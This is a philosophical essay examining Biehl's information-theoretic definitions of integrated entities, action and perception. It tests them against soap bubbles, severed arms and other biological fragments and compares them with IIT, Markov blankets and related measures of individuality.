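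A severed arm could fail the test if its pattern also specified the surroundings, as Beer's glider pattern does with its layer of white cells. Most places contain air nearly all the time, but the place where an arm's shoulder should be rarely does. If only one arm in 1,000 has air there, the cut between arm and air gives about −10 bits, so the severed arm would fail because severed arms are rare. But this is a poor solution for Biehl, since a layer of air could disqualify people in clothes for the same reason. An attached arm would also still pass if its pattern included a slice of shoulder instead of the air.

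### Wholes that score no higher than their parts

A whole pattern, such as a body, need not score higher than a part of it, such as an arm. Biehl calls a pattern's lowest SLI its complete local integration, or ι. In his simplest example, two cells each start black or white with equal probability and keep their colour for three steps. A cell that is black for all three steps has an ι of 1 bit, and so does any two-step part of that pattern. The whole pattern and all its parts each have a probability of 1/2, so cutting the whole or a two-step part in two gives an SLI of log₂((1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2)), which is 1 bit.

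In Biehl's second example, each cell changes colour 2% of the time, but this noise does not give the whole a higher ι than the part. By my arithmetic, ι is 0.971 bits for the full three steps and exactly the same for two neighbouring steps.

This happens because ι depends only on the weakest cut. A larger pattern can be cut in more ways, and one of them may be weaker than any cut through the smaller pattern. A body's ι can't exceed the SLI for removing a single hair, so the bones and muscles of one arm may well have a higher ι than the whole body.

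The parts don't even have to be next to each other. In the example without noise, the first and third steps form an ι-entity that skips the second. Biehl finds such cases counterintuitive and wonders whether they arise only because the system is so small. But this system has more of them when it runs for more steps. Every selection of two or more steps has an ι of 1 bit, so a single cell that stays black for ten steps contains 1,013 ι-entities. Something similar probably holds for bodies. Someone's left thumb and right ear make each other more probable, and if the same is true for every way of dividing the pair, they are an integrated thing too.

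A part of an integrated thing need not be integrated itself, however. Suppose we toss two coins and then place a third so that the number of heads is even. The result "heads, heads, tails" has a probability of 1/4, and every way of cutting it up gives 1 bit, so it is an ι-entity. But any two of the coins are independent of each other, so no pair is an ι-entity. We therefore can't infer from the body being integrated that an arm is too, and have to look at the arm itself. Its parts differ from the coins, since a hand makes a forearm more probable even when we ignore the rest of the body.

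### Can two things occupy the same place?

If both the arm and the body are things, they occupy some of the same space at the same time. Biehl calls this interpenetration, meaning that two different entities share at least one variable and can occur in the same history. He thinks banning it is plausible for solid objects but "somewhat problematic" for animals, whose cells may be entities too.

He has a technical reason to want a ban like this. To define what an entity perceives, he considers the different ways entities with the same past can continue, and how the surroundings change the probability of each. These continuations have to exclude one another. But a person has the same past as the pattern that matches this person until noon and leaves out the left arm afterwards. Both are present after noon, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1.

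Biehl can still pick out some continuations that exclude one another, but the result depends on which he picks. In the noisy example, the same continuation has a probability of 98.97% under one choice and 98.98% under another. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the system determines which figure is right.

For this purpose, he only needs to ban entities that share a past and then differ within the same history. An arm and its body differ from the start, as do a cell and its animal, so this weaker ban would allow all of them. He also suggests, but doesn't work out, more general ways to remove overlap.

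One option is to choose a single way of dividing up the whole history. Biehl scores such divisions like any other cut, and considers those for which every finer division scores higher. He proves that every block larger than a single variable in the divisions that meet this condition is an ι-entity, and that every ι-entity is a block in at least one of them. Blocks in the same division cannot overlap, so choosing one division would give us the arm or the body but never both. But one of these divisions has the body as a block and another has the arm, so we would still need a reason to choose between them.

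Another idea is to allow only entities of the same scale, or to allow overlap only between different scales. This works fairly well for cells, since a human body has tens of trillions of them and neighbouring cells do not overlap, so we could count cells at one scale and animals at another. It works less well for arms, because an adult's arm weighs roughly as much as a newborn baby, and if we select by size, we can't include the baby without including the arm.

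The most definite suggestion is to use the division with the lowest SLI. This gives the right answer in the example of the two unchanging cells. The finest such division has just two blocks, one for each cell's complete history, and the fragments disappear.

Minimizing the total SLI would also keep an arm in one block with its body, because merging two blocks lowers the total by the SLI of the cut between them. Two blocks that make each other more probable should therefore always merge. Cells would merge into their animal too. A severed arm would merge with the person it came from, because an arm on a table makes it far more probable that someone was attached to it earlier.

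The same reasoning would merge a mother with her newborn baby, because the baby's existence makes it almost certain that the mother was there a moment before. It would also merge the mother with her own mother, and so on back through the generations, until all related life is in one block. Biehl accepts a small version of this when he describes a dividing cell as one entity that becomes two separate patterns in space. A soap bubble would likewise merge with the child who blew it. This would remove both counterexamples, but people would no longer count as separate things either.

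That is an inference from the formula, and nobody can test it by calculation yet. Biehl and colleagues estimate that just storing the probabilities for a 7 by 7 Game of Life over three steps would take around 10^30 petabytes.

A strict ban on overlap also conflicts with Biehl's non-preclusion argument. A white blood cell that crawls after a bacterium seems as much an agent as an amoeba that does the same in a pond. If the white blood cell and the animal around it are both agents, then a definition of entities that admits only one of them is wrong.

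Deciding what counts as an organism raises a similar problem. Some biologists and philosophers hold that an organism cannot be a proper part of a larger one, or that it is less of an organism if it is. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, objects that if a beehive is an organism, the honey bee would lose this status just by living in a hive. The solitary blue-banded bee would keep it, although the two have similar anatomy and physiology.

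### Fragments that crawl, regrow and grasp

A severed human arm does nothing, but some other fragments of organisms do a great deal.

Keratocytes are fish skin cells that crawl quickly over surfaces. Verkhovsky, Svitkina and Borisy (1999), in *Self-polarization and directional motility of cytoplasm*, studied fragments of these cells. The fragments had no nucleus and hardly any other internal structures, only a membrane around the proteins that produce movement. Some were round and stationary, while others were lopsided and crawled. When the researchers briefly pushed on a stationary fragment, it contracted on one side and began to crawl, and it kept crawling after the push ended. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the lopsided arrangement of proteins drives the movement and the movement maintains that arrangement.

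The fragments also respond to their surroundings, sometimes differently from the whole cell. *Keratocyte Fragments and Cells Utilize Competing Pathways to Move in Opposite Directions in an Electric Field* (Sun et al., 2013) reports that whole cells crawl towards the negative electrode and fragments towards the positive one, so a fragment does not just continue what the cell would have done.

It is unclear whether a crawling fragment acts. It moves by itself, in a direction that depends on what is around it, but the feedback loop explains the crawling much as surface tension explains why a bubble returns to a sphere. Integration does not help us decide, because the stationary and crawling fragments consist of the same materials inside the same kind of membrane, and there is no obvious reason why one should be much more integrated than the other.

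Planarians, a group of flatworms, are a clearer case. Many can regrow a complete body from a small piece, and the zoologist T. H. Morgan reported in 1898 that 1/279th of a worm was enough. A piece can respond to stimuli before it has regrown a head. Shettigar and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchies in light sensing and dynamic interactions between ocular and extraocular sensory networks in a flatworm*, found that planarians respond to ultraviolet light even without eyes. The response through the eyes can override this reflex in intact worms, but during head regrowth there is a period when both responses are present and the reflex takes precedence.

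If bacteria are agents, it would be odd to deny that a headless planarian is one, since it moves, responds to light and rebuilds itself. It is a partial organism on the day it loses its head and a whole one some weeks later, and there is no obvious moment in between when it could have become an agent.

Octopus arms come closest to Biehl's example. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms. In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or by touch. The arm extended, and the bend travelled along it almost exactly as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The arm can therefore produce the movement without the brain, though in this experiment it needed a stimulus to start.

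Severed octopus arms can also be selective about what they grasp. In *Self-Recognition Mechanism between Skin and Suckers Prevents Octopus Arms from Interfering with Each Other* (2014), Nesher, Levy and colleagues found that the suckers of amputated arms kept grasping objects for more than an hour but did not grasp octopus skin. They did grasp a skinned octopus arm. Intact octopuses sometimes grasped amputated arms with the skin still on, which suggests that the brain can override this avoidance.

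A human arm has nothing comparable, because the cell bodies of the nerves that move it and provide its sense of touch are in or beside the spinal cord and stay in the body when the arm is severed. The severed arm's muscles may still twitch if someone applies a current, but it does not reach for things or avoid them.

The claim that partial organisms are integrated but not agents is too broad, because a planarian piece is plausibly an agent and a severed octopus arm is at least a borderline case. But the human arm is still a counterexample to the idea that every integrated thing is an agent. The other two fragments are consistent with Biehl's own view, since their parts surely make one another more probable.

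### Does the part act, or the whole?

It is harder to say what is acting when the octopus arm is still attached. When the arm reaches for a crab, we would normally say that the octopus is reaching. But much of the control is in the arm, so we could also say that the arm is acting as part of the octopus.

Mann accepts that there is agency at several levels. Cells, groups of cells and organs all sense and process information locally, and she thinks a large organism could not work otherwise. But she argues that there is still one main agent, which we can find by asking whose persistence these processes ultimately serve. Some cells in an animal destroy themselves, for example, which helps the animal survive. If a part stops working towards the survival of the whole, it may no longer belong to the agent.

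By this standard, the attached octopus arm is part of an agent, not the main agent. After amputation, its suckers still avoid octopus skin, but this no longer benefits an octopus. The keratocyte fragment has no nucleus, so it cannot keep replacing its proteins, and its crawling does little to help it survive. The planarian piece meets the standard better because its cells rebuild a worm that can feed and survive. Mann does not discuss these fragments, but her standard distinguishes them plausibly.

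Mann's standard could also help with parts much larger than an arm. Everything in a person's body except the left arm is an integrated pattern by Biehl's test. It has a brain, eyes and legs, and it walks around avoiding obstacles. If this pattern is an agent, so are the body without its right arm and the body without one toe, and one person contains a huge number of agents. Mann's standard gives a reason to count only one. The heart in the armless pattern also pumps blood to the left arm, so it helps to maintain the whole body. Biehl's theory as it stands cannot use this solution, because the solution depends on goals, which he leaves undefined.

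## Do other measures of unity avoid the two counterexamples?

The soap bubble and the severed arm both pass Biehl's test without being agents. This might be due to the details of his measure, which gives higher scores to rarer things, counts any score above zero as a pass, and allows an arm and the body around it to be separate things. Other researchers have built measures of unity that lack some or all of these features. They had other cases in mind, so what follows about the bubble and the arm is inferred from their definitions.

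A measure of unity ought to count a soap bubble as one thing, because its halves hold each other in place. A measure could avoid this counterexample by excluding the bubble for a reason other than lack of unity, but then that reason, rather than unity, would be what separates agents from mere things. A measure could also count the bubble as one thing and give agents a higher score.

### Integrated information theory

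The best-known measure of integration comes from a theory of consciousness, Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) starts from properties that every experience is supposed to have, such as unity and definite limits. It then requires the physical basis of consciousness to have matching properties. None of these properties concerns action, so IIT bears on agency only by analogy.

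Biehl and colleagues took the search for the weakest cut from early work on IIT. But their measure only compares probabilities, whereas IIT's depends on whether the parts of a system affect each other. The calculation starts with a set of units, such as black and white cells, in their present state. It cuts the connections between two parts by replacing the signals that cross the cut with noise. Then it compares how strongly the present state constrains the system's next and previous states with and without the cut. The loss at the weakest cut is the system's integrated information, φₛ. If some cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero.

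Two simple pairs of cells show how far the measures can disagree:

- **Cells that copy each other.** Each cell takes on the other's colour at every step. If both are black now, both will be black next. If one of them receives random colours instead, the probability of this falls to 1/2, so the cut costs 1 bit and IIT treats the pair as integrated. On Biehl's measure, if the starting colours are independent, the pair is two things that keep swapping places.
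- **Cells that start out alike.** Each cell keeps its own colour forever, but both always start with the same one, black or white with equal probability. Cutting between them changes nothing, so φₛ is zero. The SLI is 1 bit, because finding one cell black makes it certain that the other is black too.

Two bubbles blown by the same child resemble the cells that start out alike, and can pass Biehl's test as a single thing. IIT would improve on this by treating them as separate, since pricking one does nothing to the other. But the two halves of one bubble affect each other through the film and the trapped air, so a single bubble should still have a positive φₛ.

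IIT also has a rule about overlap, which Biehl's definition lacks. Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φₛ, but the exclusion postulate keeps only the one with the highest value. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, uses the term "cause–effect structure" for how the parts of this set constrain its past and future. The total integrated information of that structure is Φ, which is supposed to correspond to the amount of consciousness.

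Under exclusion, two overlapping systems cannot both be wholes, so the arm and the body cannot both qualify, but the one that does need not be the body. Tononi and his colleagues expect the whole in a person to be some part of the cortex, which would exclude the body because the two overlap. That part of the cortex does not overlap with the arm, so the arm could remain a whole, unless its own cells have a higher φₛ and exclude it. If it did, the arm and a piece of cortex would each be a whole but the person would not, although it is the person who acts.

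The theory might exclude the bubble in a similar way. Neighbouring patches of film pull on each other directly, while opposite sides interact only through the film and air between them. If a small patch has a higher φₛ than the entire bubble, the theory does not count the bubble as a single whole. Nobody seems to have done this calculation, and the result would be hard to see as a discovery about agency.

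Requiring a high Φ would not help either. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that simple arrangements of logic gates can have an enormous Φ while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. The standard example in the exchange that followed became a two-dimensional grid of identical gates, whose Φ grows with its size. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious. He replied that intuitions about grids are poor evidence against the theory, and that parts of the cortex are wired rather like grids.

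Tononi can give that reply because nobody can check from outside whether a grid has experiences. The reply works much less well for agency, because we can watch what the grid does. If it only updates its gates, a high Φ gives us no reason to call it an agent.

An early version of the theory, in which integrated sets had "ports-in" and "ports-out", came closer to agency, since these sound like perception and action. But Biehl knew of no formal definition of either. He also points out that researchers designed the theory for networks inside an agent, such as brains, not for finding the agents in a world.

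### Markov blankets

In 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed picking out living things by their boundaries, using a concept from statistics called the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. Friston therefore looks for independence across a boundary, rather than for parts that depend on one another, as Biehl does.

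Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, set out which states can directly affect which:

| States | What can directly change them |
|---|---|
| External | external, sensory and active states |
| Sensory | external, sensory and active states |
| Active | sensory, active and internal states |
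| Internal | sensory, active and internal states |

In their example of a single-celled organism, the internal states are those inside the cell, the sensory states belong to the membrane, and the active states belong to structures such as the protein filaments beneath the membrane.

A soap bubble fits the table too. The trapped air is internal and the air in the room is external. The outer surface of the film is sensory because the room's air pushes on it, and the inner surface is active because the trapped air pushes on it.

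Under Friston's *free energy principle*, the inside of such a thing will also look as if it is inferring what is outside. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state, which encodes a probability distribution over the external states. A bubble does this too, at least approximately. If the amount and temperature of the trapped air stay the same, the bubble's size determines the pressure inside, and subtracting the film's contribution of 4γ/r gives the pressure outside. When the pressure in the room falls by 1%, the bubble's radius grows by about a third of a percent and the pressure inside also falls by about 1%. Anyone who knew the inside pressure could calculate the outside pressure, so in this technical sense the trapped air has a belief about the room.

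The arm also has a blanket. While the arm is attached, its blanket consists of the skin and a slice through the shoulder, including the nerves and blood vessels. If the arm is severed, the wound replaces the slice.

It is hard to find something without a blanket. In the Game of Life, a cell directly affects only itself and its neighbours, so any 5 by 5 square of cells has the structure in the table. The outer ring of 16 cells is sensory, the ring of 8 inside it is active and the middle cell is internal. If the starting colours are independent, then anyone who knows the history of both rings learns nothing more about the middle cell from the rest of the grid. A grid of 100 by 100 cells contains 9,216 such squares, and all of them have this structure, whether they contain gliders or are empty.

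The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues have criticised Friston's use of blankets on related grounds. They argue that a blanket in the statistical sense belongs to a model, and that the blankets we find depend on the variables we choose for the model. It takes a further argument to show that a blanket is a real boundary between an organism and the world.

One response is to look for blankets in data. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that most of the literature on the free energy principle assumes that a blanket exists and specifies its location in advance, and it proposes algorithms for detecting blankets instead. This may answer the complaint that blankets are arbitrary, but a bubble would still have a blanket, because the paper uses blankets to define objects and types of object.

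Another response is to claim less for Markov blankets. *A Matter of Time* (2026) uses them in its theory of agency but explicitly denies that every system with a blanket is alive, autonomous or an agent. In this theory, a blanket is only another way to describe a kind of organisation that must already be there.

### Which particles are agents?

Friston and colleagues also do not claim that every blanket surrounds an agent. They call anything with an inside, a blanket and the kind of encoding just described a "particle", and they sort particles by three distinctions:

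- **Inert or active.** An inert particle has no active states, so nothing it does can show whether its inside is inferring anything. Their example is the interior of a black hole.
- **Dissipative or conservative.** In a conservative particle, random fluctuations are so small that we can ignore them.
- **Ordinary or strange.** In a strange particle, the active states do not affect the internal states directly. The inside gets information about the particle's own actions only through its senses, so it has to infer what it is doing along with everything else.

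They suggest that only strange particles may be suitable for describing the behaviour of agents. In effect, they concede that having a blanket is not enough to make something an agent.

The bubble counts as active and conservative in this classification. It is active because it has active states, and conservative because a bubble 5 cm across contains more than 10²¹ molecules of air, so the random fluctuations average out almost perfectly. Friston and colleagues write that conservative particles look purposeful because they seem to seek out preferred sensations, where "preferred" means probable. A bubble that returns to a sphere after a gust fits this description.

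But the bubble is not strange. The inner surface of the film presses directly on the trapped air, so the bubble's active states affect its internal ones. The same will be true of most things whose parts only push on each other, because pushes are mutual. A severed human arm is probably not strange for this reason. A severed octopus arm may be, since its nerves drive its muscles and receive signals about the result from receptors in the skin.

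This classification handles both counterexamples better than anything in Biehl's account of integration. But it excludes the bubble based on the direction in which one part affects another, and lacking one-way connections doesn't make a bubble less unified. The condition may also be too easy to meet. A thermostat connected to a heater seems to meet it, because the heater affects the thermostat only by warming the room.

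### Predicting one's own future

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues imagined visitors to another planet who want to find the individuals there without knowing what life on it looks like. They proposed that the visitors look for parts of the world whose present predicts their own future. They developed the idea further in a 2020 paper with the same title.

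The method divides the world into a system S and its environment E, and compares each time step n with the next. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits that knowing X saves when we describe Y. This equals the SLI for the cut between X and Y, averaged over all the values they can take. Three quantities matter:

- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how well the system's present predicts its future if we ignore the environment.
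- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's present adds to the prediction if we already know the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment adds if we already know the system.

Suppose a bubble is always in the left or the right half of a room, and at each step it goes wherever the draught is blowing. If the draught changes at random, A* and A are both 0 and nC is 1 bit, as we would expect for something the air pushes around. But if the draught keeps its direction nine times out of ten, the bubble's present position predicts its next one well. A* rises to 0.53 bits and nC falls to 0.47, although the bubble is just as passive as before. Krakauer and colleagues interpret information that a system shares with its environment as a sign of adaptation, so on their interpretation this passive bubble would count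 as well adapted to the draught.

Whether colonial individuality identifies the bubble as passive depends on what we measure. A remains at 0 here, which suggests that the bubble is passive, but suppose we instead sort films into 16 equally common grades of thickness. At each step, a film stays in its grade 95% of the time and otherwise moves to the next thinner one. Whenever a bubble bursts, someone blows a new one with the thickest grade of film. If the draught has no effect on thickness, A* and A are now both about 3.7 bits and nC is 0. By this standard, the bubble largely controls its own future, simply because its film thins slowly.

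Krakauer and colleagues would probably not object to counting a bubble as some kind of individual, because they have become more permissive over time. In 2014, they took a high nC as a sign that we had picked the wrong unit of analysis. In 2020, they treated environmental determination as a third form of individuality, with vortices in a fluid as an example. To distinguish living things from other physical phenomena, they add a *robustness requirement*: something in the individual must correct errors and keep its internal states from straying too far. That requirement is separate from A*, A and nC.

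Krakauer and colleagues' method does better with the attached arm. They start with a small system and keep adding variables, checking whether A* or A rises and nC falls. Suppose an arm goes up or down according to a random command from the brain. For the arm alone, nC is 1 bit. Once we add the brain's command to the system, nC is 0, as long as nothing outside influences the command. So an attached arm is an incomplete individual, and the boundary should expand to include the brain. They expect the expansion to stop near the edge of the body, since adding a second individual's limbs is unlikely to improve the prediction.

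The same procedure joins the two halves of a bubble, because each half's future depends on the other. It also rates a severed arm as more of an individual than an attached one, because the severed arm no longer receives commands and changes slowly, so its present state predicts its future well.

Deciding where to stop the expansion is also a problem. Krakauer and colleagues show that A* and A can never fall when the system grows, and concede that these measures therefore can't give precise boundaries without some penalty for size. Adding an unrelated rock to half a bubble even raises A*, because the rock's present predicts the rock's future. Only nC gives a reason to leave the rock out, since adding it doesn't make the half bubble any less dependent on its surroundings. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter criterion, on which a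 set of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and any addition makes the prediction worse. But raw A* never falls when something is added, so this criterion also needs a correction for size.

### Values, variables and surroundings

| Measure | Applies to | Time | Connections that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ι (Biehl) | particular values | a whole history | between the parts |
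| φₛ (IIT) | variables in their present state | one moment, with its causes and effects | between the parts, compared with overlapping sets |
| Markov blanket (Friston and colleagues) | variables | one moment or a path | between inside and outside |
| A*, A and nC (Krakauer and colleagues) | variables | one step to the next, on average | between present and future, and with the surroundings |

The difference between values and variables matters most when a thing is rare. In the earlier example, a place contains a bubble one thousandth of the time, and the SLI between a bubble there now and a bubble there a second later was 7.6 bits. If the system is instead the variable "is there a bubble here?", its A* is only 0.0013 bits, because the average includes all the moments when nothing is there. Even if each bubble stayed put for years, A* could not exceed 0.011 bits. For a place that contains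 a bubble half the time, the limit is 1 bit. So the bias towards rare things is specific to measures like Biehl's, and averaging replaces it with a bias against them.

The time span matters when two bubbles merge, because we might want to know whether one absorbed the other or a new bubble replaced both. Biehl and colleagues point out that Friston's original method draws a new boundary at each moment, so it cannot settle the question. A measure that applies to whole histories could in principle settle it, though they had not shown that theirs does.

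If a measure of unity depends on a thing's connections to its surroundings, the thing can gain or lose unity without changing internally. An arm may stop counting as a whole when it is part of something more integrated. Biehl's measure ignores the surroundings, so being part of a body can't disqualify the arm.

### Disturbing the bubble

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, starts from the problem of exact copies. Two identical bubbles have the same contents, so their contents can't show that there are two of them, but we can disturb one and see whether the other changes. Doubrovinski works with cellular automata such as the Game of Life and follows a thing through time as a chain of regions, each slightly different from the last and passing disturbances on to the next. If a disturbance in one chain does not reach another, the two chains are separate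 individuals.

He lists seven conditions for a good account of individuality and compares his own account with several rivals. On what he calls a provisional reading, neither IIT nor Krakauer's approach can follow a thing through a complete change of material or a division. The 2014 version of IIT applies to a system at one time, and Krakauer and colleagues compare fixed sets of variables.

Doubrovinski adds a test of autonomy to find which regions stand out from the rest. Disturbances inside an autonomous region reach some later region in full, while disturbances in a ring around it leave almost no trace there. He describes this as an interventional counterpart of the Markov blanket. It is far more demanding than the ordinary blanket, which any square of cells can have. In one automaton, where each cell takes the parity of its four neighbours, every pattern splits into four copies of itself.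 No region stands out in this automaton, because any other region of the same shape gives the same result.

The bubble fails this test. A gust of air moves it and changes its shape, and most disturbances of the film burst it. An attached arm fails too, because disturbances in the shoulder pass down its nerves and blood vessels.

Doubrovinski explains that an interesting example of something that passes his test needs a membrane that can break and gets repaired, which he connects with theories of self-maintenance. If the membrane consists of cells in a particular state, random disturbances of the region will break it open. If the laws themselves make it unbreakable, the boundary is trivial, because nothing could ever cross it. So his test would exclude the bubble partly because it can't mend its film, however firmly its halves belong together.

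Doubrovinski's test may also exclude organisms. A living cell can reseal a small tear in its membrane, but Doubrovinski's disturbances replace the contents of a region with arbitrary other contents, and hardly any of the possible arrangements of a cell's atoms are cells. To use the test on real organisms, someone would have to restrict it to milder disturbances and specify how mild.

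## Do action and perception rule out the soap bubble?

Biehl requires an agent to act, perceive and pursue goals as well as be one thing, so he does not need a better measure of unity to exclude the bubble. He left goals undefined, but he defined action and perception precisely enough that we can apply the definitions to a bubble. He did not do this himself, so what follows about bubbles, arms and other everyday things is our inference from his definitions.

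### Action when the laws settle everything

In a Markov chain, the transition probabilities determine how likely each event is, and nothing inside the chain can change them. An entity has even less freedom, because it is a pattern with definite values from its first step to its last. Whatever it does next is already part of the pattern.

Biehl avoids this problem by asking which events people call actions. These usually have a hidden or poorly understood cause inside some limited region, such as an animal's body. People once took lightning for the work of a god, but hardly anyone does now that physics explains it, and nobody calls a sunrise an action. Biehl believes that if we could follow everything that happens in a brain, it would seem no more like action to us than an apple falling to the ground.

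On this account, the same event could be an action to one observer and a predictable process to another. Biehl wants a definition that does not depend on the observer, so he looks for events that nobody in the entity's surroundings could predict. Suppose two different entities could have exactly the same surroundings. Every observer there would be in the same state in both cases, so none could tell which entity was present. (An observer who once knew must have forgotten, as Biehl and Polani point out.) If the two entities then change in different ways, no observer there could have predicted which change would happen.

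In Definition 76 of the thesis, an entity acts at a given step if there is another entity such that:

- the other entity occurs in a different history, and that history has a probability above zero;
- both entities occupy the same cells at that step;
- everything outside those cells is the same in both histories at that step;
- the two entities differ at the next step.

They can differ in two ways. In a *value action*, they occupy the same cells at the next step but have different colours. In an *extent action*, they occupy different cells, for example when one animal stays put and the other would have walked off. A value action need not affect anything else, then or later.

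Biehl argues that action can be defined by comparing one history with another, even though we only ever experience one, because an observer who cannot tell which entity is present has to prepare for both continuations. The history that does not happen therefore still matters to anyone who tries to model the world.

### Cells that act and cells that perceive

Biehl's definition of action is easy to satisfy. In his example of two cells that never change colour, a black top cell counts as acting because the top cell could have been white beside the same neighbour and would then have stayed white. This does not surprise Biehl, since he deliberately made the definition weak and each cell determines its own future.

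He defines perception just as broadly, as every effect the surroundings have on an entity. To find an entity's perceptions at some step, he takes all the entities that have the same past and still exist at the next step. For each possible state of the surroundings, he calculates the probability of each continuation. He groups together the states that give the same probabilities, and each group is a perception. The constant cell perceives nothing, because a black cell stays black whatever colour its neighbour is.

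In the noisy version of the chain, both cells keep their colours with probability 97%, and each of the three other combinations of colours follows with probability 1%. One entity consists of the bottom cell at the first step, the top cell at the second and both cells at the third. It starts black, and Biehl compares two continuations, one in which the top cell is white from the second step on and one in which it is black. If the top cell is white at the first step, the white continuation has probability 4705/4754 (about 99%) and the black one 49/4754 (about 1%), and if it is black, these probabilities are reversed. The entity therefore has two perceptions, one for each colour of its neighbour.

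This is a strange kind of perception, though, because the entity "perceives" the colour of a cell it is about to occupy. The bottom cell, which makes up the entity at the first step, keeps its colour 98% of the time whatever colour the top cell is, so the top cell has no effect on it. The top cell's colour matters only because the entity includes that cell from the second step on, and cells usually keep their colour.

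Perception also depends on which continuations we count, since Biehl has to leave some out when entities overlap. In his example the choice barely affects the probabilities, but in others it could affect them much more. As far as I can see, his rule would allow us to leave out every continuation except the entity's own. That continuation would then have a probability of 1 in all surroundings, and the entity would perceive nothing.

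Overlapping entities are also a problem for the definition of action. In the earlier example, a person and a pattern that leaves out the left arm after noon occupy the same cells in the same surroundings at noon, but different cells a moment later. If both are entities, the person performs an extent action at noon just because we can describe them with or without an arm. Biehl notes that his definition allows the second entity to occur in the same history as the first, and that he could add a condition to rule this out. He would need that condition, because without it nearly everything with removable parts would act all the time.

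### The bubble acts and perceives

The bubble passes even with that condition. We can divide the air into millimetre cells, where each cell's value is the amount of soap film in it. Two bubbles of the same size could start from the same spot in the same still air, one with a thin patch on its left and the other with a thin patch on its right. A moment later, their films would still differ, which makes this a value action.

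Extent actions are no harder to find. A bubble's falling speed grows roughly with the square root of the film's weight, so a bubble with a film twice as thick falls about 40% faster and soon occupies different cells from the thinner one.

The definition of action requires only that two bubbles with different films could have identical surroundings, however unlikely this is. In a lit room their surroundings would normally differ, because a film's colours depend on its thickness and the reflected light carries this information into the surroundings. But if there is any chance that stray light makes the surroundings match, the bubble still acts.

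The bubble also perceives, because a draught changes where it goes next. Suppose it drifts right with probability 90% if there is a fan or an open window on its left, and with probability 10% if there is a fan on its right. It then has two perceptions and cannot distinguish the window from a fan on its left. This assumes we have found a suitable set of mutually exclusive continuations.

The definition of perception sorts only those surroundings in which the entity can continue. A bubble therefore perceives a gentle draught but not a pin that is certain to burst it, unless we count the droplets as a later stage of the same entity.

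A severed arm passes just as easily. Two arms with different amounts of bacteria inside will decay differently in the same room, and the room's temperature affects how fast either one decays. The same reasoning applies to a pebble that the sun can warm.

### Freedom from the surroundings

Definition 76 gives a yes or a no, but there is a related quantity that comes in degrees. Researchers often model an agent as a series of internal states M that exchanges influences with a series of environment states E. For agents modelled in this way, Biehl proves that some entity acts at step t exactly when

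H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) > 0.

The left side is a conditional entropy, the average number of bits we still need to identify the agent's next state once we know the environment's present state. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed it in *Autonomy* (2008) as a measure of *non-heteronomy*, meaning that the environment does not fully determine the agent. With n different continuations, the entropy is at most log n.

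Non-heteronomy is only half of what Bertschinger and colleagues mean by autonomy. The other half is self-determination, the extent to which the agent's present state determines its next one. To combine the two, we subtract the uncertainty that remains when we know the agent's state as well:

H(Mₜ₊₁ | Eₜ) − H(Mₜ₊₁ | Mₜ, Eₜ).

This is the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues call colonial individuality. The difference between acting and being autonomous shows up even in a single cell. In the following table, the cell and its neighbour are black or white at random, independently of each other, and we follow the same cell throughout:

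| Rule for the cell's next colour | Non-heteronomy | Autonomy | Acts? | Perceives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | no |
| Keep its colour 98% of the time | 1 bit | 0.86 bits | yes | no |
| Choose at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | yes | no |
| Copy the neighbour | 0 bits | 0 bits | no | yes |
| Keep its colour if the neighbour is white, switch if it is black | 1 bit | 1 bit | yes | yes |

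The two conditions exclude a cell that copies its neighbour, because it does not act, and a cell that nothing outside can affect, because it does not perceive. But most ordinary objects meet both conditions, since they depend partly on their own state and partly on their surroundings. Even the cell in the last row meets them, and it is about as simple as a thing can be.

Requiring a high score for autonomy does not help much either, since the constant cell has the highest score possible for a single bit. Bertschinger's summary of the work, *Autonomy* (2009), reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and a cell that never changes has a perfect memory of its colour. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a review, describes proposals on which a system has more agency the better it predicts itself, so the constant cell would have a high degree of agency.

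These results also depend on what we take the thing to be. In the earlier pair of cells that copy each other, the top cell never acts, because its next colour is always its neighbour's present colour. If we instead follow a black value as it hops from the top cell to the bottom one and back, that entity does act, since a white value could have started in its place. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) makes the related criticism that measures based on correlations over time are limited in how well they distinguish a system from its environment.

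### An action that is only noise

Biehl worries most about a case in the noisy chain where two entities are identical at the first step and have identical surroundings. At the next step, one occupies the bottom cell and the other the top cell. By Definition 76 this is an extent action, but nothing about either entity explains the difference, so it must be due to noise.

Biehl anticipated this problem. Nobody can predict a truly random event, so by his reasoning it would be the most fundamental kind of action, but he did not want to call it an action. He relied on integration to rule it out, because a random event is independent of everything else and so he did not expect it to be part of an entity.

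I think that last step is mistaken, because a random event can be independent of the past without being independent of the future. If a cell switches colour by chance and then keeps the new colour, the switch makes that colour far more probable at later steps. SLI works the same way in both directions of time, so a random event can become part of an entity through its consequences. It still needs a connection to the earlier steps, but any amount above zero is enough.

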